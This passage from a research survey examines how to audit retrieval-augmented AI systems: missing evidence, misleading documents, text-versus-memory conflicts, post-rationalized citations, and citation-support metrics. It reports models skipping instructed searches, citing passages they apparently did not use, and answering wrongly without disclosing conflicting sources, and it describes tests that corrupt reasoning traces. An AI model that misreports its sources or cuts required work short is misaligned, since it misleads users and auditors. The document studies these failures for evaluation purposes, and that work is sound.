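That leaves about three or four percentage points to explain. Writing more doesn't account for them, since the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more when reasoning over the gold context than with iterative retrieval and still scored lower. The gold context is also unlikely to have been too long, at only about 750 tokens for a four-hop question. Staging itself may help, or the searches may have found useful text missing from the gold paragraphs, such as another name for a compound or a more direct statement of the answer. By its last step, the iterative system had about 18 passages in view, each up to 220 words long. Giving a model all the passages from such a search at once would help distinguish these two explanations.

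Astaraki and colleagues recorded a coverage gap when, for at least one hop, no passage retrieved during the run mentioned the key entity or relation. Among questions that a model could not answer from memory, accuracy was 77.9% without a gap and 49.2% with one. Harder questions probably have more gaps, so missing evidence may not account for the whole difference. The models still answered about half of the questions with gaps correctly, perhaps by remembering or guessing the missing fact, so a correct answer does not show an auditor that the search found all the necessary evidence.

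The study also measured whether models follow an instruction to search for evidence even when they already know the answer. The procedural compliance rate covers questions with at least two hops that a model had answered correctly without passages. It is the share of these on which the model found evidence for every hop or kept searching after the first, mandatory search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100% and nine other models scored above 90%, but GPT-5 scored 68.2%. On 124 of its 390 questions, GPT-5 stopped after one search although evidence was still missing, which a test of answers alone could reward as efficiency.

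A model can have a high compliance rate even if many of its attempts fail. Llama 3.3 70B complied on 98.1% of its questions, but found the full chain of evidence in only 66.5% of the runs where it complied. When GPT-5 complied, it found the full chain 89.1% of the time. Llama therefore needs to search better, while GPT-5 needs to search more often.

### Adding one misleading document

A system can also find the wrong thing and stick to it. In the chemistry study, accuracy was 84.8% in ordinary runs but 30.9% in runs where the search fixed on a similar but irrelevant family of compounds. The questions in those runs may also have been harder. *DRNOISE* (2026) controls for difficulty by running agents on the same task with and without a misleading document. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records, such as ledgers and delivery logs. Either set is enough to work out the correct answer, but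 no single record states it. The misleading version keeps all the records and adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

Four of the five models did well without the misleading document, but their accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points when it was added. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. The wrong answers usually matched the one in the document.

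GPT-5.4's logs suggest that the misleading document led it to stop searching early. The average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. Yet every run with the misleading document also retrieved at least one truthful record. Even without that document, GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly but retrieved a complete set of records on only 45, so it gave at least 36 correct answers without a complete set. It may have combined parts of both sets or guessed from a short list of candidates.

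In one logged task, the agent, GPT-5.4, had to name the supplier whose safety certification was valid on 30 April 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. Without the misleading document, it searched five times and correctly answered Palisade Coatings. With the document, it searched nine times and answered Rook Machining, the supplier given as the wrong answer. By the seventh search, it had received records showing that Palisade had a current certification and three punctual deliveries, and that a Rook shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the record of that late delivery again.

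More searching would not have helped here, because the agent already had the decisive records. Another logged run failed because the agent hadn't found the evidence it needed. It stopped after two searches that returned the same five documents, none of which contradicted the false answer. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

GPT-5.4 can usually resolve the conflict when it has all the evidence. Given every record without having to search, it answered all 100 tasks correctly when the misleading document was left out and 91 when it was included. In the ordinary search setting, a general instruction to verify the answer raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. A more specific instruction raised it to 67, but it included a warning that summaries might conflict with records, so the agent didn't have to discover that possibility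 itself.

In its answer about Rook Machining, the agent should at least have reported that its sources conflicted. An agent with only some of the records does have a reason to trust a published summary, and the records are reliable only because the benchmark's designers made them so, but neither of these fair objections excuses the answer.

### Whether the passages ground the reasoning

A system can also be right for reasons that its passages don't support. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested for this with 33 questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. They asked each question with the right passages, with those passages mixed among distracting ones, and with misleading passages. The models gave an answer and a short explanation, and a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well the passages supported the explanation. Of the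 18 models in the published results, 13 answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but their reasoning scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The reasoning score is the judge's confidence, not the share of explanations that were sound, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that one explanation in five was bad. According to the note accompanying the results, the score also covers only the open-ended questions, not the multiple-choice ones, so it can't show that any particular correct answer rested on ungrounded reasoning. Some of the reasoning questions were also debatable. Many models answered that a therapist could give feedback on a patient's writing in the first session. The clinicians who reviewed the results explained that therapists typically avoid specific feedback but may comment on things like how long the patient wrote.

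To locate the problem more precisely, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) split each question into facets, smaller questions that each ask for one fact, in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*. They scored every retrieved passage against every facet. A model then answered each facet in three ways: from the passages alone, from the passages and its own knowledge, and without passages. If the model failed without passages but succeeded with the passages alone, they labelled the evidence "helpful". If the passages were relevant but the model failed with them alone and succeeded in either of the other two ways, they labelled the evidence "overridden", meaning that the model had ignored it.

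On questions from HotpotQA, Elchafei and colleagues classified the evidence as overridden for 42.3% of facets and helpful for 37.6%. Retrieval found nothing relevant for only 5.8%. Their worked example casts doubt on their conclusion that the main problem is models ignoring good evidence. The question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. For the facet about who played in the game, the best passage had a high relevance score of 0.82. When told to use only the passages, the model declined to answer. When it could also use its own knowledge, it correctly named Billy Vessels, but the support score for that answer was 0.00.

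Elchafei and colleagues counted this as overridden evidence. But if the passages didn't contain the answer, there was no evidence to override, and declining was correct. The method assumes that relevant passages are sufficient to answer, so the 42.3% probably includes many facets for which retrieval had failed.

More detailed logs would not fully solve this problem, because a log records what a model received and wrote but not how it processed the text. In the supplier case, GPT-5.4 may have missed the arrival time, failed to connect the late shipment with Rook Machining, or picked up the delay but still relied on the misleading document. The searches and the final answer are consistent with all three. A written reasoning trace might suggest which explanation is right, but it may not reflect what produced the answer. Many logs are also incomplete. Li and Zhao's logs kept only part of the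 text returned from inside each paper, so an auditor can't always check whether the crucial sentence reached the model.

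## Whether the supplied text or the model's memory controlled the answer

A search log can show that a passage reached the model, but the model may still have answered from memory. An auditor can check for this in the answer as a whole or in a single citation. An answer shows context compliance if the supplied context controls what the model writes, even where it conflicts with the model's parametric memory. For a single citation, reliance, or citation faithfulness, means that the model used the cited passage to produce the claim rather than adding the citation afterwards.

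Compliance with the retrieved context and reliance on the cited passage can occur separately. Suppose a model learned in training that Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969, but two retrieved passages misprint the year as 1959. If the model takes 1959 from the first passage and cites the second, it has complied with the context without relying on the passage it cites. Now suppose the model never learned the year, reads 1969 in a passage, and repeats it with a citation to that passage. It has relied on the passage without complying, because it had no conflicting memory for the passage to override.

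An auditor tests compliance by creating a conflict between the passages and the model's memory and checking which one the answer follows. Testing reliance requires finding out what a particular passage contributed to the answer. A compliance test can't show whether the model relied on a passage it cites when the passage and its memory agree. For example, a model may answer 1959 after someone changes the date in a passage from 1969, but may still have written 1969 from memory when the passage was unaltered.

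### Conflicts between text and memory

Researchers call a disagreement between the supplied text and the model's memory a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a text that names London as the capital of France, followed by a question about France. It credits Longpre and colleagues with showing in 2021 that models often gave a memorized answer when the text contradicted it.

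By 2024, models were often making the opposite mistake of trusting a wrong text over a correct memory. *ClashEval* (2024) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They followed the text in 84% to 90% of cases where only the text was right, but they also adopted its wrong answer in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases where only their memory was right. All five followed the text less often when it was wrong, perhaps because models tend to be surer of memories that are correct.

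### Should a system follow text it has reason to think false?

The argument for following the supplied text is that a company gives a model documents because the model's memory is out of date, or because the documents are private and the model never saw them. A model that rejects whatever contradicts its memory will also reject a new price or an amended law. Readers can also open and check a cited page, which they can't do with a model's memory. Context-Aware Decoding, a method Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the model's word predictions with and without the supplied text and uses the difference to push the answer towards that text.

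*FaithfulRAG* (2025) also aims to keep answers faithful to the retrieved text, but warns that suppressing the model's memory often makes the model more likely to misread that text. In its method, the model states the facts it remembers, compares them with the passages, and reasons about any conflict before answering.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* that following the retrieved text more closely can be the wrong behaviour if the text is false. For example, an accurate report of a web page that repeats the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis does not help someone who asks whether it does. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues similarly object that methods for reducing hallucinations often conflate being true with being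 faithful to the retrieved evidence.

Whether a system should follow the supplied text or its own memory may depend on the task. According to *Task Matters* (2025), the same text can help when a task calls for an answer grounded in the text and do harm when the task calls for the model's own knowledge. A lawyer who asks what a contract says needs the contract's wording, even if one of its clauses misstates the law. A patient asking about a drug is better served by a system that questions a dubious page.

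An auditor can accept a system that follows the supplied text or one that follows the model's memory, provided it discloses which it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. The system could then correct a false passage without misleading readers about the correction's source. If the model instead silently corrects a passage's 1959 to 1969 and still cites the passage, the citation sends the reader to a page that contradicts the answer.

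### Having the model state both answers

Chen, Qian and colleagues also built a diagnostic called Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which is meant to reveal which source controlled an answer. In principle, compliance involves two probability distributions:

P(answer | question) and P(answer | question, context)

The first describes what the model would answer from memory, and the second what it answers after reading the context. A model complies when the second determines its answer although the first points elsewhere. The commercial models in the study did not give access to these probabilities, so CDD has the model put both answers into words. Its prompt sets out five steps:

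1. Extract the answer that the context implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two answers and decide whether they conflict.
4. If they do, isolate the premises that cause the conflict and judge whether they violate established history or science.
5. Resolve the conflict and give the most factually reliable answer.

If the context includes the claim that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, the model should write "yes" at the first step and "no" at the second, detect the conflict, reject the claim and answer "no".

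The test set, Epi-Scale, contains 2,250 items drawn equally from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and the fact-verification dataset FEVER. Each item has a clean record with its original context and an altered record with a changed one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four types of alteration: a swapped name, a shifted time, a logical contradiction or distracting evidence. In a manual check of 200 altered records, 92% contained a valid conflict.

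The same model then answered the altered records with several different prompts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt | Swapped name | Contradiction | Shifted time | Distraction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no context | 43.7 | 40.7 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard: answer based on the context | 58.4 | 56.0 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
| Prefer established facts if the context conflicts with them | 79.3 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
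| CDD | 88.0 | 83.2 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 |

CDD raised average accuracy by 15.1 percentage points over the standard prompt. A simple instruction to prefer established facts, without the five steps, raised it by 10.5 points. The remaining gain came mostly from swapped names and contradictions, where there is one false statement to isolate. For shifted times and distractions, the difference between CDD and the standard prompt is within the margin of error.

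On the clean records, accuracy was 84.9% with the standard prompt and 67.2% with CDD, so questioning the context cost almost 18 points when the context was right. Chen, Qian and colleagues combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low:

harmonic mean = 2 × clean × altered / (clean + altered)

standard: 2 × 84.9 × 63.0 / (84.9 + 63.0) = 72.3

CDD: 2 × 67.2 × 78.1 / (67.2 + 78.1) = 72.2

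The two prompts perform about equally well when clean and altered contexts are given equal weight. This weighting favors CDD, because a real system would probably encounter far fewer false contexts than true ones. On these figures, CDD would give more correct answers overall only if more than about 54% of contexts were false.

The altered records also don't cleanly separate the influence of text from that of memory. Gemini answered 44.7% of them correctly with no context and 63.0% with the altered context, so the altered text helped more often than it hurt. CDD even did better with the altered text than with the original text for the same items. Chen, Qian and colleagues suggest that many alterations left other clues to the answer, and that their string-matching scoring may give credit for hedged answers. Hedging could explain CDD's better result with altered text if CDD tends to name both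 candidate answers when it detects a conflict.

In a harsher test, Chen, Qian and colleagues took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and supplied the most common misconception about each as the only context. Accuracy was 15.0% with the standard prompt and 62.0% with CDD. However, they didn't ask the same questions without context, so some of the wrong answers may have come from the model's memory rather than the supplied text. The standard prompt also told the model to answer "based on the context", so a model that repeated the misconception was following instructions.

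To check whether CDD helps only by making the model write more, the researchers tried a sham prompt of similar length. Its five steps were to restate the question, restate the context, list the names and key terms, identify the type of question, and answer. It scored 40.1% on the altered records, below even the standard prompt, so writing more does not by itself produce the gain. But the two prompts also differ in their goal. The sham prompt's instruction is to answer "based on the context", while CDD's is to give the most factually reliable answer, so a model that followed the sham prompt perfectly would often give the false answer. Formatting errors may have lowered the sham score too. Leaving out CDD's third step reduced its accuracy to 66.0%, and leaving out its fourth reduced it to 65.1%.

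CDD takes about three times as much computation as a standard answer. In a version that uses less computation, Gemini first scored how strongly the context contradicted its own answer, and only high-scoring records went through the five steps. It used them on 30% of the altered records and reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with the roughly 67.5% that choosing the same number of records at random would have given. Gemini's conflict scores were apparently a poor guide to where the extra steps would help.

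### Corrupting the written reasoning

The steps that a model writes under CDD, or its trace, may not be what determines its answer. Chen, Qian and colleagues tested this with a method that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023 for step-by-step reasoning. They inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the trace and had the model finish its answer. If the answer depends on the trace, accuracy should fall. They measured the relative drop:

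sensitivity = (accuracy with the original trace − accuracy with the corrupted trace) / accuracy with the original trace

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, corrupting the trace reduced CDD's accuracy on the altered records from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64.1%. With an ordinary prompt to think step by step, accuracy fell only from 63.7% to 61.1%, a relative drop of 4.1%. The corrupted trace had little effect on the accuracy of three Claude models, even though CDD had raised it from 79.0% to 81.2% for Haiku 4.5, from 76.0% to 80.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 79.4% to 82.0% for Opus 4.6. Their sensitivities ranged from −3% to 7%, with negative values meaning that accuracy rose slightly after the corruption.

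Chen, Qian and colleagues conclude that an improvement in accuracy can carry over from one model to another even if the mechanism does not. This is plausible, but the test doesn't identify the mechanism in either family. For Gemini, the inserted sentence combines a false statement with something close to an order, so the answers may have changed because the model followed "I will trust the context completely". Changing only the answer recorded at the second step would be a cleaner test.

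Cutting the trace off after the second step reduced Gemini's accuracy to 32.6%, below the 44.7% it achieved with no context. The interruption therefore probably disrupted the output format as well as removing the reasoning.

For Claude, low sensitivity could mean that the trace has no influence, or that the model used the trace but identified the inserted sentence as a mistake and ignored it. Chen, Qian and colleagues ran each version once and did not test the differences statistically, so they rightly do not treat the small changes as proof of no effect.

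A deeper problem is that in CDD's second step, the model gives its "memory" answer with the context already in view, so the context can shape what it reports as its own knowledge. Given a passage that misprints Bong's birth year, the model might write 1959 at both the first and second steps. It would then find no conflict, and CDD would miss a case in which the context had completely overridden the model's memory. Asking the question beforehand in a separate conversation, without the context, would give a more independent record of the model's memory.

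### Citations attached afterwards

A model can answer from memory, then look for a passage that seems to fit and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, preprint, December 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Most citation tests check for support but not for the causal effect.

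If a citation reflects where an answer came from, adding irrelevant text should not change the citation when the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, using five documents for each. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of another document, and ran the question again.

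In one case, researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered Carl Weathers and cited the Nixon passage along with the two documents it had cited before.

The results depended on which document received the phrase:

| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
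|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant document the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are shares of the cases in which the planted phrase appeared again. The 57% figure is the share of those phrases that received a citation. Ordinary answers involve no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't show that 57% of the model's normal citations are unfaithful. But the paper's abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and Jain and Vedam (2026) repeat that description in *CUE-R*.

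The experiment proves that a few matching words can attract a citation from this model, but it can't prove that the original citations were post-rationalized or that the answers came from memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have taken Weathers's name from one of the first two documents and then added a needless citation to the Nixon passage. Command R+ cited an average of three documents for each statement, so an extra citation was not unusual. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not verify their assumption that adding the phrase leaves the rest of the model's processing unchanged.

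For the published version, they checked whether the altered documents could have supplied the answers. When the model received only the altered document, it produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases. It did so in roughly 30% to 40% of cases when given all the documents it had originally cited for the phrase. The altered documents therefore seem to have been worse sources, as intended. More surprisingly, the model often failed to reproduce the phrase even with the original documents. Some of the original citations may have been unfaithful, but the model's answers also vary when the context changes even slightly.

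Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They added four words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the added words had to displace the original citation. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims from Natural Questions, for 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text. The one-citation rule may account for much of the gap between these results and the 57%, though the models and scoring methods also differed.

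Khan and Bhuyan also added a control without the planted words. It changes nothing for uncited passages, because removing the words restores the original context and the original answer. It matters a great deal for passages that the model already cites elsewhere in its answer. The model had cited all of these passages before the planting, so the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them afterward, counting a citation anywhere in the answer, is not evidence of post-rationalization.

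Even with this control, a moved citation can be explained in more than one way. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the summary of a Batman cartoon about the Joker, and the citation moved to the cartoon. They describe this as citing a source the model did not use, but concede that the altered summary does contain the words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might be following its instructions. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result.

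The same study tested whether training a model to search also improves its citations. Three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B using rewards based mainly on correct final answers post-rationalized about as often as the original model. One of them, R-Search, did slightly worse on RAGTruth. The study was too small to rule out modest improvements, but there is little reason to expect any because the reward never depends on which passage the agent cites.

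### Removing the passage itself

Changing the passage that a model reports using tests reliance more directly. In CUE-R, Jain and Vedam gave a model five passages for each question and picked one as the target, preferably one that the model reported using and that the dataset marks as necessary. They ran the question again after removing the target, replacing it with a passage that does not support the answer, or adding a second copy of it. The table gives the share of correct answers on HotpotQA.

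| Change to the target passage | Qwen3-8B (200 questions) | GPT-5.2 (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 67.0% |

Many of the correct answers depended on the target passage. For example, when asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake, Qwen correctly answered 9,984, but without the passage about Brown County, Kansas, it answered "Unknown". In a separate control with no passages, Qwen answered only 22.0% of questions correctly, so memory can't explain most of its success with retrieval.

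When the answer survives the removal, the result is less informative. The model may never have used the passage, or it may have used it the first time and then found the same fact elsewhere. Jain and Vedam studied 51 questions for which the search had returned at least two necessary passages. Removing one of them lowered the answer's word overlap with the correct answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing both lowered it by 0.49. For seven questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the model fail. An auditor who removed one passage at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. Memory can also hide reliance on a passage, since a model that read 1969 there might still recall the year when the passage is gone.

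Jain and Vedam also measured changes in behaviour beyond the answer. Their trace divergence score gives 50% weight to changes in which passages the model reports using, 30% to whether the answer changed, and 20% to changes in the model's stated confidence. For Qwen, the score was 0.63 after removal and 0.07 after duplication. Part of the 0.63 is automatic, because the model can no longer report using a passage it doesn't have. The 0.07 shows that an extra copy can change the model's behaviour even when accuracy stays the same. The score has a basic weakness for auditing reliance, because it depends on the model's own report of what it used, and the audit can't assume that report is accurate.

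### Reading the model's activations

Some researchers look for signs of unfaithful answers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. This avoids rerunning the question with different passages, but it requires access to the model's internals.

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, average the activations from the most informative words of an answer into one vector. A separate model turns the retrieved text into another vector, which a simple linear conversion makes comparable with the first. LatentAudit then measures how far apart the two are:

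distance = √((answer − evidence)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (answer − evidence))

The matrix Σ describes how the difference between the two vectors normally varies. Using its inverse to compute the distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the difference normally varies little. LatentAudit flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold set on a small labelled sample.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, LatentAudit scored 0.942 with Llama 3 8B. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer has a larger distance than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.948 as a judge but took about five seconds per answer, while LatentAudit took less than a millisecond.

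These results are more about whether the evidence supports the answer than whether the model relied on that evidence. Yu and colleagues created the bad examples by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicts it. The labels therefore reflect whether the answer agrees with the evidence, so a detector trained on them can't learn to flag an answer that came from the model's memory if the evidence also supports it.

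Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, try to separate reading from remembering at the moment when the model writes the number of a citation. Language models of this type contain attention layers, which bring in information from earlier text, and feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts. FACTUM computes four scores:

- Contextual alignment measures how closely the model's internal state at the citation matches the source text it is attending to.
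- Attention sink usage measures how much attention goes to the very first token, which may help the model combine information from a long text.
- Parametric force measures the size of the change that a feed-forward layer makes to the model's internal state.
- Pathway alignment measures whether the attention and feed-forward layers push that state in the same direction.

A simple classifier combined these scores to detect citations whose source did not support the claim. On reports written by Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.737 on the same kind of scale as LatentAudit, but about two-thirds of the citations it flagged were false alarms. The test is harder than Yu and colleagues' because the errors arose naturally in long reports based on up to 15 documents, but it includes only 107 bad citations for this model.

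Citations that the source supported tended to have higher parametric force. Dassen and colleagues take this as evidence that memory helps a model cite correctly by corroborating what it reads. Post-rationalization could produce the same pattern, since a model that already knows a fact can write it from memory and then find a passage that supports it. The labels don't show which explanation is right, because a larger model assigned them by judging only whether the source supported the claim.

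To train or test a detector that tells whether an answer came from the passages or the model's memory, researchers would need answers whose origin they already know. Questions about invented events, like those in NeoQA, could supply answers that came from the passages, and questions about famous facts missing from the passages could supply answers that came from memory. Neither would provide labels for the hardest case, a famous fact that the cited passage also states.

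## Whether the cited passage supports the claim

Readers can open a cited passage and check whether it supports the claim, although they cannot see whether the model used it. To audit support systematically, an auditor splits the answer into claims, matches each claim to the text that should support it, decides whether the text does so, and combines the verdicts into a score. Choices at each step can change the score.

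### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Splitting sentences into separate claims affects the score. Suppose an answer reads "Bong Joon-ho, who directed Parasite, was born in Daegu", and the passages name the director but not his birthplace. An auditor who counts sentences records one failure out of one, while an auditor who counts claims records one out of two.

In their study of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each overview as a list of claims, each stating a single fact, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone. Two annotators then checked the lists for 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims broke the rules, but the model had missed 273 claims, about a sixth of the total, so an audit of the lists would not check them.

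The auditor next chooses which text may count as evidence. This can be the passages cited for the claim, every passage cited in the answer, or everything the system retrieved. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages the overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the supporting page was cited for a different sentence.

For the verdict itself, many auditors use a model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Others ask a general language model. The basic verdicts are supported, contradicted and not addressed, but Xu and colleagues used five:

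| Label | Claim in an AI Overview | Content of the cited pages | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact, stated directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | The end time in 2025 and the ceremony's usual length | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 2023 on one page and 2024 on another | 1.4% |
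| Incorrect | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
| Omitted | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Claims labeled clear or vague counted as supported, and the rest counted as unsupported. Some vague claims therefore counted as supported even though they were more specific than their sources.

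A single verdict can also hide a disagreement between sources. Jenkins and Cardei give the example of a claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. Their method returns a list of supporting passages and a list of refuting passages for each claim. They used 2,000 labelled claims to set the cut-off for each list so that, when the search had found a correct passage, the list should include at least one at a chosen rate. When they aimed for both lists to include a correct passage at least 90% of the time, both did for 92.1% of the claims that had evidence on each side. The target rate can be expected only for claims like those used to set the cut-offs. On a different dataset, the success rate of a single list fell as much as 12.7 percentage points below its target.

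### Faithfulness, citation recall and citation precision

The simplest score is the share of claims that the supplied context supports. *Ragas* (2023), an automated method for evaluating RAG systems, calls this faithfulness. Despite the name, the score doesn't measure whether the system relied on that context to produce the claims.

Faithfulness also doesn't depend on which passage the system cited for which claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two scores that do, as part of ALCE, an early benchmark for checking citations automatically. Citation recall is the share of claims that are supported by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that meet two conditions. The claim's cited passages must together support it, and the passage in question must either support the claim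 alone or be one that the others can't support the claim without.

Suppose a system answers with four claims about Parasite, using the passages about the director, the birth year and the award:

| Claim | Cited passages | Support in the supplied context | Support in the cited passages | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bong Joon-ho directed Parasite | Director | Yes | Yes | 1 of 1 |
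| Parasite's director was born in 1969 | Director, birth year, award | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Parasite won an award in 2019 | Birth year | Yes | No | 0 of 1 |
| Bong Joon-ho was born in Daegu | None | No | No | None |

The three scores are:

faithfulness = claims with support in the supplied context / all claims = 3/4 = 75%

citation recall = claims with support in their cited passages / all claims = 2/4 = 50%

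citation precision = citations that count / all citations = 3/5 = 60%

The claim about the award accounts for the gap between faithfulness and recall. The system had the right passage but cited the wrong one, so a reader who follows the citation will not find the fact. The claim about the year of birth has full recall, but its citation to the award passage is unnecessary.

ALCE's precision rule can penalize useful citations. For example, a system might support the claim that the director of Parasite was born in 1969 by citing one passage that names the director and another that gives his birth year. If it also cited a passage that supports the whole claim alone, the rule would treat the first two as irrelevant, although together they provide the same evidence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with citations that partially support a claim.

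Some later audits are stricter and compare the claim with one passage at a time. No single passage in the example connects the film with the year 1969, so all three citations for that claim would fail, and the share of accurate citations would fall from 60% to 20%. If the auditor had rewritten the claim as "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969", the birth-year passage would have been enough. Citation scores can therefore differ because of how the auditor words the claims and compares them with the passages.

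High citation scores don't show that an answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it earned almost perfect scores, so their benchmark, ALCE, also measures fluency and correctness. To check citations, ALCE splits answers into sentences and uses an 11-billion-parameter inference model to test whether the cited 100-word passages support each one. On questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", 49% of ChatGPT's answers lacked complete support from their citations. A model that answered from memory and added citations afterwards was often correct, but its citations were much worse, so this kind of post-rationalization often shows up as missing support.

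### Support from relevant passages

A passage can support a claim and still be the wrong evidence for the question. Suppose someone asks what a phone plan costs today, and the search returns both the current price list and last year's. The supplied context supports an answer that gives last year's price, so that answer counts as perfectly faithful.

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides a test that can catch such answers. Professional annotators labelled every passage retrieved for 2,366 questions, more than 35,000 passages in total. They judged that 31.2% answered the question, 26.4% gave related information, 7.8% were outdated and 26.6% were irrelevant, and they labelled the remaining 8.0% "unknown".

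GPT-4o then judged the answers of 11 models. An answer passed the ordinary factuality test if it adequately addressed the question and the supplied passages supported every sentence that needed support. The relevance-aware test was the same, except that only passages labelled relevant counted as support. The table gives the percentage of passing answers for four of the models.

| Model | Support from any passage | Support from relevant passages |
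|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 66.6 | 60.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 52.9 |

On the second test, Nova Pro overtakes Gemini, and Claude drops almost 16 points, falling behind GPT-4o. Claude's answers apparently drew more often on irrelevant or outdated passages. GPT-4o failed the ordinary test most often of the four models, and Sorodoc and colleagues suspect that it added facts from memory. These models date from 2024, so the scores are more useful for showing the effect of the relevance requirement than for describing current systems.

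All the scores look low partly because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole answer. In a separate check of 300 answers that people wrote for the benchmark, annotators found support for 97% of 2,340 claims. The other 3%, about 70 claims, could fail up to a quarter of those answers under an all-or-nothing rule.

Scores were also higher when more of the retrieved text was relevant. Gemini passed the relevance-aware test on 77.1% of questions when more than two-thirds of the passages were relevant, and on 43.2% when fewer than one-third were, though the questions with poor passages may also have been harder. For 427 questions, the annotators found that the passages could not support any answer, so the right response was to say so. GPT-4o did this most often, but only 31.1% of the time.

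The relevance-aware score doesn't distinguish between answers that fail because a sentence has no support and answers that fail because the support comes from a passage that an annotator rejected. An auditor who reports both tests can tell how much each failure contributes. An auditor could also filter by source quality. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) separately measures how much answers rely on credible and non-credible sources.

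GaRAGe also reports citation precision and recall, but these compare a model's citations with the ones human writers chose for the same question. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a precision of 49.9% and a recall of 71.9%, so it cited most of the passages the writers chose, along with many others. Some of those others may well have supported its claims, so the figures are not comparable with ALCE's.

### Which claims count as failures

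Audits disagree about whether a true claim without support is an error. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, tested AI agents on 230 real financial requests and counted a claim as hallucinated only if it was both ungrounded and refuted. A model first checked whether the agent's trace, the record of what it had retrieved and calculated, supported the claim. It then looked for outside evidence where the trace was insufficient or conflicting. This gives four outcomes:

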